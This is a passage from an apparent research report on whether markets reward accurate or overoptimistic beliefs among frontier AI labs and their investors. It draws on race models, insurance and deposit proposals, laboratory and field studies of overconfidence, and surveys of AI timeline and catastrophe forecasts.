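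The cancellation holds only if waiting does not reduce the risk. Suppose instead that if one player waits, the rival takes longer too, and the extra safety research raises π to 92%. Waiting then costs $800 billion on average instead of $1,000 billion. Deploying first is still better when D is $10 trillion, but waiting is better by $50 billion when D is $20 trillion, so the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can restrain the players.

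Whether the rival will deploy anyway matters just as much. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which the players have not yet started racing. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The practical disagreement is over whether a player can still persuade its rival to hold back.

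Tan's argument also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser received 40% of the prize, the players in the example would not race until the prize reached $556 billion. Tan is writing mainly about states such as the US and China, and the assumption fits today's labs poorly because OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars from competing products. The labs do face a milder pressure to race. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

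### Smaller accidents and money posted in advance

Markets could still select for accurate beliefs about catastrophe indirectly, through smaller accidents. A lab that is careless about extinction may also be careless about security breaches or models that damage customers' systems, and it can lose customers and money over these because the market still exists afterwards. Tan argues that survivable and existential disasters would come from the same failure to make AI do what people intend, so reducing the risk of one should reduce the risk of the other. But the link could be weak, because a lab might fix the frequent faults that annoy customers and neglect a rare one that has never happened.

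Tan doubts that a serious accident would stop a race by itself, because a higher estimate of D cancels out just as a lower one does. An accident would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. Fear after a disaster can also last too long. In a chapter with Xiaowen Lei, Li finds that Chinese generations who lived through economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward keep less of their wealth in risky assets, even if similar disasters are unlikely to recur. An AI accident could likewise replace investors who are too optimistic about safety with investors who are too pessimistic.

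Legal liability gives labs a more direct reason to form accurate beliefs, but a court cannot collect after extinction, and before that it can take only what a lab owns. Tan therefore proposes that labs deposit money before deployment, with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A lab would forfeit its deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. A lab that was too optimistic about passing the safety tests would pay for its mistake while the market still existed.

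The deposit would have to be twice D, or $20 trillion in the example, to make the players in the model wait as long as society would want. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum but argues that smaller deposits would help. By Tan's formula, a deposit of $1 trillion would raise the prize needed to start the race from $111 billion to $222 billion. But the formula assumes that a lab loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe. If a lab lost it for every uncertified deployment, as proposed, the threshold for deploying without a certificate would be $1,222 billion.

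Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. One way to do this is a windfall clause, an advance agreement to distribute the profits of advanced AI. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 48%. This would remove most of the reason to hurry without requiring agreement on who is right about safety.

### How far insurance can go

Insurance can make accurate safety beliefs profitable even in years without accidents. Suppose a careful lab has a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident that costs $20 billion, and a careless lab has a 1% chance. An insurer that can tell them apart will charge the careful lab at least $40 million a year and the careless lab at least $200 million, to cover its average losses. After ten quiet years, the careless lab has paid $1.6 billion more. It therefore grows poorer in quiet years, which made the optimist richer in the extinction example.

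*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insured companies have less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for their losses. Insurers can counter this by monitoring customers, making them bear part of each loss, refusing to cover dangerous practices or funding safety research. But insurers sometimes fail, and some have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

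Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because bystanders can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Frontier AI looks like a promising use of insurance for this reason, and because Trout considers overconfidence common in a young industry with many venture-backed companies.

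The labs that most need this insurance are the least likely to buy it voluntarily. A careless lab that puts its own chance of the accident at one in ten thousand would value the cover at about $2 million and refuse to pay $200 million. Trout therefore recommends that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The best insurer would be a specialised monopoly, ideally one that the developers own jointly, so that each has a reason to watch the others. The rules would bar a lab from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

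Even a compulsory scheme could cover only part of the harm. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warned that insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes, and that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

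Limited insurance capacity most weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a lab with $20 billion of cover reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The public's expected losses fall by $50 billion a year, but the insurer's expected losses, and so the fair premium, fall by only $100 million. For extinction, the fair premium is zero because the insurer would never have to pay a claim.

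Regulation can address the risks that insurance cannot, because a rule against releasing uncertified models takes effect before any harm is done. An overoptimistic lab would lose time and sales when its model failed certification, no matter how large the possible catastrophe. But the outcome would depend on the regulator's beliefs about safety, and markets cannot test whether those are accurate either.

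## What experiments and field data show

The evidence on selection concerns beliefs about financial outcomes, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction. Laboratory experimenters set the true odds, so they can measure how wrong each person's beliefs are. Field researchers usually have to infer beliefs from behaviour, which makes it hard to tell a mistaken belief from a taste for risk.

### Biased traders in the laboratory

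The most direct test uses the Monty Hall problem. A prize lies behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but most people think the odds are even.

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, had people divide their wealth between consumption and a pair of securities whose values depended on this problem. Most participants formed badly biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority who judged the odds correctly consumed close to the best amount.

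The finding about consumption matters because, in theory, biased traders can survive by saving more than accurate ones. Under Blume and Easley's survival index, a trader who believes the odds are even when they are two to one would have to save about 6% more than a trader who knows the true odds. If the accurate trader saves 90% of their wealth each round, the biased one must save more than 95% to survive. If both save 90%, the biased trader's relative wealth typically halves every 12 rounds. If the biased trader saves only 80%, it halves every four rounds, and overspending accounts for about two-thirds of the decline.

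Kendall and Oprea's result supports the market selection hypothesis, but it depends on the same people making two mistakes. Both may come from difficulty with this kind of reasoning. The Monty Hall error is an error of belief, but it isn't overoptimism, because a person who thinks the odds are even doesn't expect an especially good outcome. A founder who reasons well but is overoptimistic might not overspend.

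Prices can become accurate long before biased traders run out of money. *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?* (2004) reports an earlier Monty Hall experiment in which prices were wrong when every trader in a group made the error, but two unbiased traders competing with each other were enough to correct the prices. Two investors also set the price in the funding round described earlier, but they were the most optimistic ones, because the sceptics could not bet against them.

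Mistaken people may also choose to stay out of a market. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this with 2,153 people and 15 problems that people often get wrong. After answering each problem, participants in groups of ten could bet on their answer, bid for a bonus that rewarded a right answer, or cast votes for their answer in a committee, depending on their group.

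Only 28% of the answers were right. But people who answered correctly bet 64.8 points on average, against 47.4 for the others, so they staked about 36% of the points despite being 29% of the bettors. This happened even though almost everyone was overconfident. People who were right put their chance of being right at 76% on average, and people who were wrong put it at 64%.

Overconfidence does little harm to a group's decisions if everyone is equally overconfident. In an auction, for example, adding the same amount to every bid doesn't change who wins. Overconfidence does more harm when people who are wrong are as sure as people who are right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across the 15 problems, and betting, bidding and voting reduced the error more when the correlation was higher.

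Two of the problems where this filter failed resemble decisions that investors in AI labs face. One was a test of the winner's curse, in which people bid for a company. Those who got it wrong bet slightly more than those who got it right, so betting made the error worse. The other concerned regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. An investor who mistakes a founder's lucky run for skill overlooks this tendency. People who got this problem wrong were, if anything, more confident in their answers than those who got it right.

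Participants earned about $12 on average, and losses did not carry over from one problem to the next. The experiment therefore tests who chooses to take part, unlike Kendall and Oprea's, which tests who keeps their money.

### Volunteering for a contest

In a 1999 experiment on starting a business, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tried to separate overconfidence from a taste for risk. In each round, students in a group of 12 to 16 each decided whether to enter a market with a fixed capacity. The best-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others. With a capacity of four, nine entrants would break even as a group, and twelve would lose $30.

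The same people played both versions, so a general taste for risk should have affected both equally. More of them entered when the ranking depended on skill, and entrants' profits were lower. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and many entered even though they expected the entrants as a group to lose money, because they expected to beat their rivals.

In half of the sessions, the experimenters told volunteers in the recruitment notice that skill would affect their earnings. Excess entry was much greater in these sessions, and entrants lost money on average in the skill rounds. People who thought they were good at trivia had volunteered, but they didn't allow for the other volunteers thinking so too. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. It probably applies to frontier AI, where almost every founder has good reason to feel exceptionally able, and so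 do their competitors.

Grieco and Hogarth dispute this explanation, arguing that people enter because they like gambles on their own competence and that overconfidence "plays no role". Their experiment supports this argument, although it also shows reference group neglect. Camerer and Lovallo's comparison with games of chance can't settle the matter, because a person may dislike roulette and still enjoy betting on their own skill. If Grieco and Hogarth are right, excess entrants are bold but don't necessarily have false beliefs.

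Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that too many people enter easy contests and too few enter hard ones. People notice that a task is hard for them and forget that it is just as hard for everyone else. Building a frontier model is extremely hard, so this error alone would produce too few labs.

Camerer and Lovallo's participants learned their ranks only at the end and could not go bankrupt, so selection could not operate. In contest experiments where poor performers risk losing their place to a newcomer, participants compete less fiercely and earn more, partly because many adapt quickly.

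Jehiel's theory predicts that founders will learn the wrong lesson from other people's results, because they see only projects that somebody chose to carry out. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested this with an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes, and found strong evidence that players ignored how those outcomes had been selected. The experimenters could measure this error of belief directly because they knew what the missing projects would have earned.

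### Households that trade too much

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied the accounts of 66,465 American households at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $100 would have grown over six years to $269 in the market and to $191 for the most active traders.

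At that rate, an active trader's wealth halves relative to the market's about every 12 years, much faster than in Yan's model. But the mechanism is different. Active households earned about the same as others before costs, so most of the shortfall went to brokers and dealers, and little went to investors with better forecasts.

Barber and Odean offer overconfidence as the explanation, but the accounts record only trades, not beliefs. So in a 2001 study they used gender as a proxy, because psychologists had found that men were more overconfident about finance than women. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced their annual returns by 2.65 percentage points, compared with 1.72 for women. This supports their explanation but does not prove it. Other economists have since reproduced the gap between returns before and after costs in a model of fully rational households, and adding irrational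 traders did not improve the fit.

The average household also favoured small companies and shares that rise and fall more than the market. Any extra return it earned for taking these risks did not cover its trading costs, at least during these six years.

### Founders' forecasts

Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 American entrepreneurs in the 1980s and found that 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% thought that a business like theirs had a chance of 70% or more. These answers suggest that many were too optimistic, but the survey did not compare each forecast with what happened.

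Landier and Thesmar made that comparison in France. The national statistical office asked people who had started or taken over a business in 1994 or 1998 what they expected over the following year. Answering was compulsory, and 85% of the 1994 group replied. Landier and Thesmar matched the answers to tax records for 39,540 firms. They classed a forecast as too high if the entrepreneur expected the firm to develop but it closed or its sales grew by less than 3%.

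People's forecast errors in the first year had a correlation of 0.14 with their errors three years later, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. A single forecast may prove too high because of bad luck, but luck in the first year should not predict luck three years later, so some of these people must have been persistently optimistic or pessimistic. Because the correlation is small, most of any single error was noise.

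The French data can show that some groups are more optimistic than others, but not how optimistic founders are on average, because it is unclear what entrepreneurs mean by "develop". Hiring is easier to count, and founders' errors in predicting it were balanced. Using the addition of one employee as the test, 14% of the 1994 group did better than they had expected and 13% did worse.

Relative to their results, founders were more optimistic if they had more education, had started a business before, were pursuing their own new idea, or were building a firm from nothing. Founders with experience in the industry were less optimistic. Landier and Thesmar explain much of this by self-selection. Suppose a business would earn its founder $2 million if it succeeded, and the true chance of success is 40%. Equal numbers of potential founders estimate that chance at 20%, 40% and 60%, so they are right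 on average. If their alternative is a job worth $700,000, those who estimate 40% or 60% will start the business, and their estimates will average 50%. If the job is worth $1 million, only those who estimate 60% will leave it.

People with excellent alternatives therefore become founders only when they are unusually optimistic about their venture, and the effect is stronger when their information is less reliable. A well-paid researcher who leaves an AI lab to start another has both excellent alternatives and unreliable information about the new lab's prospects. This selection favours overoptimistic founders even if nobody's psychology is flawed, and it happens before investors choose whom to fund.

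Landier and Thesmar then tested their prediction that optimists choose short-term debt. They measured the share of a firm's bank debt that consisted of credit lines. This share was about three percentage points larger for entrepreneurs whose forecasts proved too high than for those whose forecasts were correct. The difference stayed the same when Landier and Thesmar allowed for whether the firm closed before its third birthday. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because banks lend to risky firms only for short periods and risky firms disappoint more often.

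A single forecast error is mostly luck, so three points probably understates the effect of optimism. In their 2006 draft, Landier and Thesmar used each entrepreneur's error three years later to isolate the persistent part. The estimate rose almost tenfold, and an increase of one standard deviation in the forecast error went with a share of bank debt in credit lines about 20 percentage points higher. This figure is valid only if the later bias is related to the original loan solely through the founder's earlier optimism, an assumption they call a "leap of faith". In the abstract of the version published in 2009, they mention only the correlation after controls for risk. The link between optimism and short-term debt is therefore fairly secure, but its size remains uncertain.

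These firms were also very small. The new ones typically employed one or two people and had sales of no more than €200,000, and hardly any had venture capital.

### Poor founders and rich averages

The payoffs to invention and entrepreneurship resemble the repeated bet described at the start, in which the average return was good but most players lost money. Thomas Åstebro's *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003) followed 1,091 inventions. Only 75 reached the market, and 60% of those lost money. Six returned more than 1,400%. An investor who had backed all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year, more than a safe asset paid but less than early-stage venture funds earned over the long run.

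In a 2007 study, Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza examined inventors who had submitted their ideas to a Canadian programme for evaluation and been advised to stop. Of these inventors, 29% kept spending money on their ideas and 51% kept spending time. The inventors were more optimistic and overconfident than the general population. Optimism and the amount already spent helped to explain who carried on, but overconfidence did not. This is unusually good evidence that optimism and overconfidence have different effects, because the study measured both in the same people.

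Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) studied American founders whose companies had raised venture capital over about twenty years. On average, founders received $5.8 million when their company was sold or listed, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars. If three-quarters get nothing, the rest average about $23 million each. Someone with $1 million of savings and a risk aversion of γ = 2 would value that gamble at about $315,000, before subtracting the salary they gave up. Hall and Woodward did a fuller calculation using the actual spread of payoffs and found that the value to a risk-averse founder was only slightly above zero.

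This result measures founders' payoffs, not their beliefs. A founder who accepts these terms may overestimate the chance of success, care little about risk, or enjoy the work. All three explanations also fit less glamorous businesses. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that after ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than they could have expected from a job. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* points out that founders also tend to persist even when their returns look low for stakes so concentrated and hard to sell.

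### Chief executives and their options

Researchers often infer managers' optimism from how long they hold their stock options. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares all depend on one company, so a cautious executive should cash in options once they are worth a lot. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed executives who kept valuable options until the last year before they expired as overconfident. In this report's terms they were overoptimistic, because they expected the share price to rise further. They did not systematically profit from waiting, which suggests they were not acting on inside information.

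In a 2008 study of 394 large American companies, Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. Their companies' share prices fell by about 0.9% on average when they announced one, compared with 0.12% when other executives did. The gap was widest when the company had enough cash to make the acquisition without outside funding.

David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012) used similar measures for 1993 to 2003 and reached a more favourable conclusion. Firms with overconfident chief executives spent more on research, obtained more patents per research dollar, and had patents that later inventors cited more often. The benefit appeared only in innovative industries, and firms with overconfident chief executives also had more volatile share prices.

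The two results are compatible if the typical executive is too cautious about research but not about acquisitions. Optimism would then offset the caution about research, as it does for the cautious investors in Borovička's model, but it would worsen the winner's curse in acquisitions. Building a new model is more like research, while outbidding rivals for scarce chips is more like an acquisition. However, more patents do not necessarily mean more profit, and holding options is a rough measure of overconfidence that partly captures tolerance for risk.

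### What investors reward in a pitch

Venture investors respond to displays of optimism, whether or not the founder is actually optimistic. In a study first circulated in 2021, Allen Hu and Song Ma used software to rate the faces, voices and words in 1,139 videos that start-ups had submitted to American accelerators, which give young companies money and advice. Start-ups with more positive and passionate pitches were more likely to receive funding. Among the funded start-ups, however, those with more positive pitches later did worse.

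Start-ups with enthusiastic pitches did worse than the others once funded, which suggests that investors accepted worse companies because the pitch was good. Hu and Ma also ran an experiment, which showed that delivery sways investors mainly by giving them inaccurate beliefs. They measured the investors' error but not the founders', and a founder who sounds certain may still have doubts.

An older study, published by Xiao-Ping Chen, Xin Yao and Suresh Kotha in 2009, found instead that judges of business plan presentations favoured founders who seemed well prepared, and that visible passion had no effect. Competition judges study a full plan and can ask questions, while accelerators screen short videos from many strangers. Passion may therefore matter most when investors have the least information. That would limit how much it helps a frontier lab raise billions of dollars, though perhaps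 not how much it helps a new lab with a famous founder and no product.

Keith Hmieleski and Robert Baron (2009) used a questionnaire to measure the optimism of 201 American founders. The more optimistic founders' companies grew more slowly in revenue and employment, especially in fast-changing industries. However, the questionnaire measures general hopefulness and does not compare founders' forecasts with actual results.

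Investors may be no better calibrated than founders. In a 2001 study, Andrew Zacharakis and Dean Shepherd asked 51 venture capitalists to predict whether companies would succeed and to say how sure they were. They classed 96% as overconfident, meaning that the investors were more sure of their predictions than their accuracy justified. This doesn't show that the investors expected too many successes, but it weakens the assumption that an investor who takes control from an optimistic founder will see the situation more clearly.

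### The failures nobody counts

Survivorship bias arises when a sample leaves out people or companies that failed. It can make optimism seem to raise earnings when it actually lowers them. Suppose 1,000 overoptimistic founders each have a 5% chance of making $100 million, and 1,000 realistic founders each have a 50% chance of making $20 million. The rest make nothing. The overoptimists earn $5 million on average and the realists earn $10 million. But a researcher who interviews only successful founders will meet about 50 overoptimists with $100 million each and 500 realists with $20 million each. All of the richest founders will be overoptimists, so optimism will seem to explain their success.

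The field studies differ in how well they avoid this problem.

| Study | Measure of optimism or confidence | Are failures in the sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Barber and Odean | Heavy trading | Yes, since households needed an open account only in 1991 |
| Landier and Thesmar, forecasts | Forecast compared with sales | Mostly, though some tiny or short-lived firms are missing |
| Landier and Thesmar, larger debt estimate | Forecast errors that persist | No, only firms that lasted five years |
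| *The Return to Independent Invention* | None, only returns | Yes |
| Hall and Woodward | None, only payoffs | Yes, among founders who raised venture capital |
| Malmendier and Tate | Options kept too long | Few, because firms had to rank repeatedly among America's largest |
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Options and press coverage | Only while the firm stayed on the stock market |
| Hu and Ma | Positive delivery | Yes for funding decisions, but later results cover only funded start-ups |
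| Hmieleski and Baron | Questionnaire on outlook | No, only firms still operating |

These samples probably make confident chief executives look better than they are, because an executive whose acquisitions ruined a company, or whose research produced nothing for years, was less likely to remain in them. The favourable result on innovation is therefore less secure than the unfavourable one on acquisitions. Hmieleski and Baron's result is also more convincing, because even among the companies that survived, those run by optimists grew more slowly.

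### Where the laboratory and the field part ways

Self-selection has the most consistent support. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, people who volunteered for a contest of skill overestimated their chances. Among French founders, those with better alternatives and newer ideas were the most optimistic. Optimists would be common among founders even if investors did not favour them, because they are already common among the people who seek funding. Hu and Ma's study suggests that some investors also favour them.

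The evidence also fits the theory that diversified backers want more risk than founders should want. The inventions Åstebro studied made money as a portfolio, although most of the inventors did not. Venture-backed founders did well on average, although most received nothing. But the portfolio of inventions earned less than venture funds did, so an investor could gain more by choosing carefully than by backing everyone willing to try.

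The experiments and field data don't directly support the more surprising theory, that optimists grow richer than accurate investors by earning a larger risk premium. Kendall and Oprea's biased traders overspent, and Barber and Odean's active traders lost money to trading costs. Neither study isolates mild optimism about a whole market, which is the kind that increases wealth in theory, and the advantage builds up too slowly to detect easily in six years of returns.

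The laboratory and field results differ most clearly on saving. Biased participants in the laboratory consumed too much and invested too little, which speeds up selection against them. But optimistic inventors kept putting money into their projects after experts had told them to stop. Extra saving rescues optimists in the models, but it could not rescue these inventors because most were putting the money into a single project that would never sell.

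The laboratory and French findings also differ on whether errors get corrected. In the laboratory, where everyone could trade on the same terms and the answer soon became known, two unbiased traders could correct a mispricing. In France, some founders were still making the same kind of error three years later, and sceptics had no way to profit by betting against them.

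## What investors and developers believe about AI

People who study AI disagree by decades about when it will match human workers, and their estimates of the chance that it will kill everyone range from almost zero to almost certain, so some of them must be badly wrong. Forecasts of AI progress and revenue have only a short record so far, but the optimists have done better than one might expect.

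### When AI will match human workers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in a 2022 survey. But the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Researchers who named the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for particular years implied 34 years.

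The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates. It reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

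These dates assume that AGI arrives, so they make the panel's forecast seem bolder than it is. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question also asks panellists to predict one another's opinions. The institute corrected an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would choose such an AI over the best human research team in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

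Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their boldest forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2.

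In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

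Their disagreement is smaller than their dates suggest. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, and each bets the same sum as investors with logarithmic utility do. After an explosion, Kokotajlo would be 2.5 times as rich as Erdil. Without one, Erdil would be 1.6 times as rich as Kokotajlo. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should then favour the winner by the same ratio, which is too small to settle who judges AI better.

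People who run AI companies tend to expect faster progress than other experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in November 2025, it found industry leaders far more optimistic than experts and the public. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some leaders of frontier labs expect AGI within one to four years. They also note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Different definitions of AGI therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

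### How past forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025, made around the end of 2024, with the results. The forecasters were optimistic, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
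| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On four of the five tests, AI did at least slightly better than this group expected. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. One year of test scores can't easily show which camp is right, because people who expect human-level AI later don't necessarily expect slow progress on tests. Some of them, like Erdil, doubt that the tests measure what matters.

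*AI 2027* made bolder predictions, which at first proved less accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% on the data available by July 2026. METR's estimate in November then implied that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The forecasters also moved their own dates earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the biggest move came in November. Forecasters who make full use of their evidence can't predict the direction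 of their next revision. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but they could also mean that even this group was slow to accept the evidence.

The expert panel's forecasts were probably slower still. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

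Specialist knowledge has not made short-term forecasts much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, pandemics and other dangers. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, experts in these subjects were no more accurate overall than superforecasters.

### Revenue and returns

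Forecasters' biggest error in 2025 was underestimating revenue. Some of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold.

A forecaster who published a personal scorecard in Planned Obsolescence had also greatly underestimated revenue, though they had somewhat overestimated test scores. Even *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the company reached about $20 billion.

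All these people missed the same boom in the same year, so their errors should be counted as one observation. They were also forecasting from outside the labs, and a lab's managers can be too optimistic about revenue even when outsiders are too pessimistic. OpenAI's 2026 revenue, as noted earlier, has run nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Labs sign computing contracts based on their managers' forecasts, not those of outsiders.

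Beliefs about revenue can also affect beliefs about AI progress. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues used revenue as one way to estimate when AI will automate coding. If steep discounts had inflated a lab's sales, forecasts using this method would be too optimistic about both revenue and progress.

In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble. A month later, for the first time in about twenty years, more managers said that companies were investing too much than said they were investing too little. They could have been right even though revenue beat forecasts, because revenue doesn't include what a company spends to earn it. But a manager who thinks AI shares are overpriced may still hold them, hoping to resell at a higher price or fearing that clients will leave a fund that misses the boom, so investors' opinions about a bubble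 are a poor guide to what they will fund.

Few investors publish forecasts that anyone can check, but the venture investor Nathan Benaich does so every year in the State of AI Report. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether 23 failures is more than Benaich should have expected.

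People who forecast AI's technical progress well may not forecast its revenue well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture, which increasingly affect how AI develops. For example, the 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

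### The chance of catastrophe

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For the version that asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

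Superforecasters have been much less worried. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for experts. The two groups have been equally accurate on short-term questions, so their records give little reason to prefer either figure.

Some leaders of AI labs estimate a higher risk from AI than the median researcher does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% that year. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" in a June 2025 interview, though he gave no figure and was optimistic that humanity would cope.

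*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is a November 2026 interview with an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano saw a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if labs press ahead as fast as they can.

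These estimates don't all measure the same outcome, since AI could go very badly without causing human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which quotes one researcher's estimate of 99.9%, warns that definitions of "doom" vary and that the figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop. Public statements also require no sacrifice, and may even help a company, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Still, investors have given enormous sums to founders who say openly that AI may be catastrophic, so funding doesn't depend on a stated belief that AI is safe.

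### Who enters the field

AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that experts may expect AI early because people who expect it early are more likely to become experts. A person's view of AI depends partly on knowledge and partly on traits such as general optimism, and hopeful people are more likely to choose a career in AI. Those who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to specialise in AGI. In a collection of past forecasts, AGI researchers were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, who in turn seemed more optimistic than people outside the field. AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early, by on the order of decades.

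AI Impacts concedes that greater knowledge could explain the same gap. Most later evidence counts against a bias large enough to shift forecasts by decades. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast dates moved 13 years earlier, and in 2025 AI matched or beat the forecasts on most of the tests. Superforecasters, who were not selected for their interest in AI, now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. They also expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

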